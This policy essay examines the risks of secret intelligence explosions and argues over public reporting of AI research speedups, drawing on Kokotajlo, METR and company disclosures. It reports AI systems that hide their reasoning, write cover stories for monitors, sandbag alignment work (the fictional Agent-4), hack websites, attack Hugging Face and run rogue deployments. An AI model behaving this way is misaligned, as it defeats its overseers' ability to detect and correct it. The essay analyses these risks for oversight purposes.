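Kokotajlo distinguishes ordinary alignment failures, which developers can find and fix, from those that lead the AI to stop people noticing and fixing them. A single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers. He compares AI developers with SpaceX, which understands its rockets in detail and still loses them in test flights. SpaceX's engineers can learn from an explosion, but an AI that hides its goals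 gives its developers no such warning.

In his testimony, Kokotajlo gave three reasons why these failures will get harder to spot. AIs increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. They are also getting so good at hacking that they might be able to tamper with the evidence. He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone through some alignment training and had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

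One reason for optimism is that current AIs mostly seem well behaved, though how far this will carry over to much stronger ones was another point of disagreement in Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil. Another is that people noticed the attack on Hugging Face. But METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

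"Probably" is still a strong word for a situation nobody has been in, and *AI 2027* is more nuanced than the essay on this point. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers do catch Agent-4. It gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage the work. Other tools show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The danger in this scenario is that a few people under great pressure see the warning signs and continue anyway.

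Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove this danger. Patel argues that a model too untrustworthy for the public is also too untrustworthy to build its successor. This isn't true of every risk, since a company might withhold a model because strangers could use it to make a bioweapon, which its own researchers aren't trying to do. But if the worry is that nobody can control the model, letting it design the next one seems worse than releasing it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same thing: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

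### Power for the people in charge

If the AIs do have the goals their developers intended, the people who set those goals would have a huge workforce that is smarter than everyone else and does what they want. Kokotajlo thinks they could use it to take over the US government. He hopes they would hand power back, but he expects even well-meaning leaders to be tempted. For example, they might fear prosecution for reckless decisions they had made along the way, and ask their AIs how to avoid it.

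Competition could limit this power, since several companies are close to the frontier. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its best one to three AIs. Even then, only about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. A small lead could also become a large one. A company working at 25 times the normal pace makes about four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, so a rival two months behind may do little to limit its power.

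Developers could also train their AIs to refuse to help anyone seize power. Kokotajlo's list of decisions still to be made includes whether an AI should disobey its creators, or even report them, if they appear to have become corrupt. But the creators would make that decision, and in a secret project nobody else would know what they had chosen.

Elected officials might intervene in an intelligence explosion, but only if they know it is happening. In *AI 2027*, Congress starts issuing subpoenas only after the October leak. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees.

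## Would public reporting help, and how much is already reported?

Even if a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, the case for companies publishing reports on their research still depends on whether the reports would help somebody do something useful. They could also do harm, such as showing rivals what works.

### What outsiders could do with the information

The AI Futures Project's essay on secret AGI training lists three benefits of Kokotajlo's requests as a package. The largest is that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research. This is plausible as a headcount. If fifty people at a company do this work now, ten thousand outside researchers would be 200 times as many. But the outsiders would have less time and computing power, and would know less about how the company trained the model,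 so the gain in useful work would be smaller.

Limited outside scrutiny has already uncovered mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility of a large speedup before full automation.

Companies can also learn from one another's failures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the AI in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that it hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. If OpenAI's troubles had stayed secret, Anthropic might not have looked.

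The second, more modest benefit Kokotajlo expects is that the same small group would still make the decisions, but after hearing from a much more representative range of people. The third is that a tiny group would be less likely to seize power, because the rest of society would know more about what was happening.

A figure for research speedup would contribute little to the first of these, because knowing that research is going three times as fast doesn't help anyone find a flaw in a safety case. It would help more with the third. If one company's multiplier rose from 2 to 10 while its rivals stayed at 2, Congress, the courts and the public would have some warning that the company was about to pull far ahead.

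### Would reports make the race worse?

Kokotajlo once objected to openness because he thought announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also no longer believes that the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI is for good people to build it first, since he expects good people to be tempted to seize it too.

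Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out what is going on through spying and hacking, whatever the American public knows. Published safety cases and capability scores would then mostly give Beijing information it already had or that wouldn't help it go faster. He concedes that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks company leaders and the White House will exaggerate this downside.

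His claim about rivals was stronger in April 2025 than it is now. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written after a wave of incidents with misaligned agents, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A company that is holding back could race harder, and it might do so if it heard that a rival's research had sped up to 4x.

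On the other hand, a company that is holding back very much wants to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Without reports it has to guess, and under competitive pressure it will probably assume the worst. OpenAI's proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), similarly warns that a lack of shared measurements and transparency could intensify competition. Reporting therefore seems more likely to support restraint than to undermine it, as long as all the frontier companies report.

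### Publishing a speedup without publishing the methods

How much a report would help rivals depends on what is in it. For *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project roughly guesses that 67% of algorithms would leak with full publication, 47% with filtered reports, and 14% under a stricter variant that keeps researchers on site. These estimates are for entire research programs, whereas a company could publish its multiplier twice a year without revealing any algorithms. Rivals could still learn from the multiplier how much they could gain by using AI in the same way, and they would learn more from a detailed account of which jobs the AIs do. So there is a reasonable case for publishing the total and keeping some of the breakdown confidential.

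The project prefers the regime with the most leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret AI projects that use leaked algorithms. If the research stays confidential, regulators have to rely on experts at the companies they regulate. Full publication would also weaken the incentive to race. At present, for example, a company might develop models whose reasoning humans can't read, for fear that a competitor will do it first. If everyone could see and copy the result immediately, going first would bring little advantage. Publishing only the speedup wouldn't have this effect, because the algorithms would still be secret and valuable.

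The project also acknowledges that if companies can't hide embarrassing results, they may avoid the research that produces them. This applies to modest reporting too, since a company that had to publish any estimate of its speedup might decide not to make one. A reporting rule would therefore have to require companies to make the estimate as well as publish it.

Séb Krier objected that the plan commits to too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. The project replied that its proposed slowdown would allow ten more years for experiments, and that openness would let many more people learn from them. Both can be right, because the plan would leave a lot of room for learning about AI, but making every frontier company publish its research is a huge commitment.

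Feasibility is a bigger problem. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls the idea "a very tall order", because the US government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the US would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra would still like it to happen, partly because METR's study of four companies' internal models was so hard to produce. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment, and it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them.

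Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and wants those auditors to publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their verdicts. Companies could then copy safety methods that work elsewhere, and scientists with no stake in going faster could join the debate. Readers could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Publishing the evidence would suit a speedup figure, since most of the disagreement is about how to derive the number from the evidence.

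### Could companies bend the number?

A company looking for investors would like a high number, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may share information selectively for this reason. The report came out of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. OpenAI has already reused one of its research statistics in an essay on what AI can do for business customers. The statistic may be accurate, but a company is unlikely to choose an unflattering one for such an essay.

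A company that fears regulation has the opposite incentive. It can satisfy both investors and regulators without lying, by telling investors how much work its agents do and telling regulators about the bottlenecks.

Anthropic's reporting shows how hard this would be to detect. Its safety policy includes a threshold at twice the rate of progress before AI assistance, just above the company's private estimate in August. The estimate may well have been honest, but Anthropic set the threshold, made the measurement and decided how much of the evidence to publish. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other frontier company would change the threshold or find another way around it.

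Fixed definitions and methods would help, but the best protection is probably an outside reviewer who can see the raw data, because readers can't tell from a published total whether someone miscounted a survey answer.

### Would anyone act on it?

In *AI 2027*, the White House grasps what is happening only in August 2027, when OpenBrain's multiplier is 25. A speedup of 2x or 3x had been easy to dismiss. This is awkward for supporters of reporting, because METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about 2x. An accurate report today might be dismissed too, since research going twice as fast with AI sounds like good news about productivity.

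Better data might not settle the argument among experts either. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, so both groups may be able to fit the same new evidence into their views.

A series of reports would be harder to dismiss than a single one, especially if the multiplier rose from 2 to 3 to 5 within a year. It would also help to decide in advance what happens at each level, because it is much easier to agree on a limit before anyone has reached it. For illustration, a multiplier of 3 might trigger an outside audit, and a multiplier of 5 might require the company to publish a safety case before using its next model internally.

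Even without triggers, published data can correct a false impression. In August, OpenAI restricted research on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of the model's hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If OpenAI hadn't published these figures, someone who heard about the restrictions might have thought that its research had slowed a lot.

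### What the companies publish

Those figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, the most detailed voluntary disclosure so far of how a company uses agents in its research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

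This doesn't mean research was going 3.1 times as fast. If a researcher sets three agents to work on the same bug all day, that counts as three agent-workdays even if none of them fixes it. Humans also intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, among those that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

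OpenAI was fairly candid about these limits. It warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its usage statistics because of bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record high, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown. OpenAI gave no overall multiplier, so outsiders can tell from its report that agents are doing much more of the work than in January, but not how much faster the algorithms are improving as a result.

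Voluntary reporting also lets a company choose what to leave out. According to Fortune (2026), a few days before OpenAI published its report, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it.

Anthropic has published more about the results of its agents' work. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the second figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. It also tested Claude's judgment on 129 research sessions in which a human had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude judged that Anthropic's best model had suggested a better next step than the human in 64% of them. This result is less impressive than it sounds because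 Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and expects to do so every three to six months. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic didn't plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than anything it had released. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. So the public can compare at least some of Anthropic's internal models with its earlier ones, as Kokotajlo wanted, though most researchers can't test Model 2.

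Outside reviewers see more than the public does. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received some unpublished results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of research acceleration.

Google DeepMind seems to publish less on this subject than OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) notes that Google has a safety framework and documents some information about its models. Google DeepMind also took part in METR's study, but it doesn't appear to have released comparable figures on agent use or research speed.

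### What the law requires

Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that the transparency laws passed so far reveal little about how far research automation has gone. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the rules cover internal models to some extent. Most of the information reported under those rules goes to officials.

| Law or bill | What it requires on internal models | Who sees it |
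|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | State officials |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents; a detailed report on each model once it is on the market | EU officials; the public gets a summary of the framework |
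| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Code, data and weights on request, but with enforcement only after external release | Federal officials |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (federal bill) | Nothing specific to internal models; information on how companies train and test their largest models | The public |

None of the rules in the table specifically requires companies to report how much AI speeds up their research. A company might mention a speedup in a quarterly summary if it considered the speedup a catastrophic risk, but California and New York don't require the underlying data and have no independent way to check the summaries. Both states' rules also depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a term neither law defines. The public can read general safety frameworks. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its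 published framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code.

This had changed little by September. In its report that month, OpenAI argued that the law should require companies to "publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. It promised to keep reporting "even without such a requirement". Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules and shared measures of RSI (Lehane, 2026). Lehane also wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress.

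OpenAI's detailed proposal from June would require less public disclosure than "publicly track" suggests, because a company could comply in full without telling the public how much its research had sped up. Companies would publish redacted reports describing how they track progress toward RSI, but they would give the measurements themselves to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Independent assessors would check those measurements, examine internal deployments, and send their findings to CAISI as well.

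Khan (2026), in a markup of *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the company would write its own report and choose its own redactions, and that there is no agreed measure of RSI to report. Khan wants the law to specify what goes into the reports, how often companies file them and who settles disputes over redactions. A regulator would receive an unredacted copy so it could check whether the public version was complete.

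Toner and colleagues suggest a similar division, with sensitive details going to the government and more general reports to the public. They also warn that strict legal duties to report could backfire. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies were already willing to share information informally, and that a legal duty might lead them to run everything past their lawyers. A statute could also lock in measures that soon become outdated. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a public estimate of research speedup and letting CAISI update the method.

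Kokotajlo's argument depends on the figures going to the public as well as to CAISI. CAISI is part of the executive branch, and he expects a company with a secret AGI project to tell the White House about it. If only CAISI received the figures, others, including most of Congress, might still not know that an intelligence explosion had begun.
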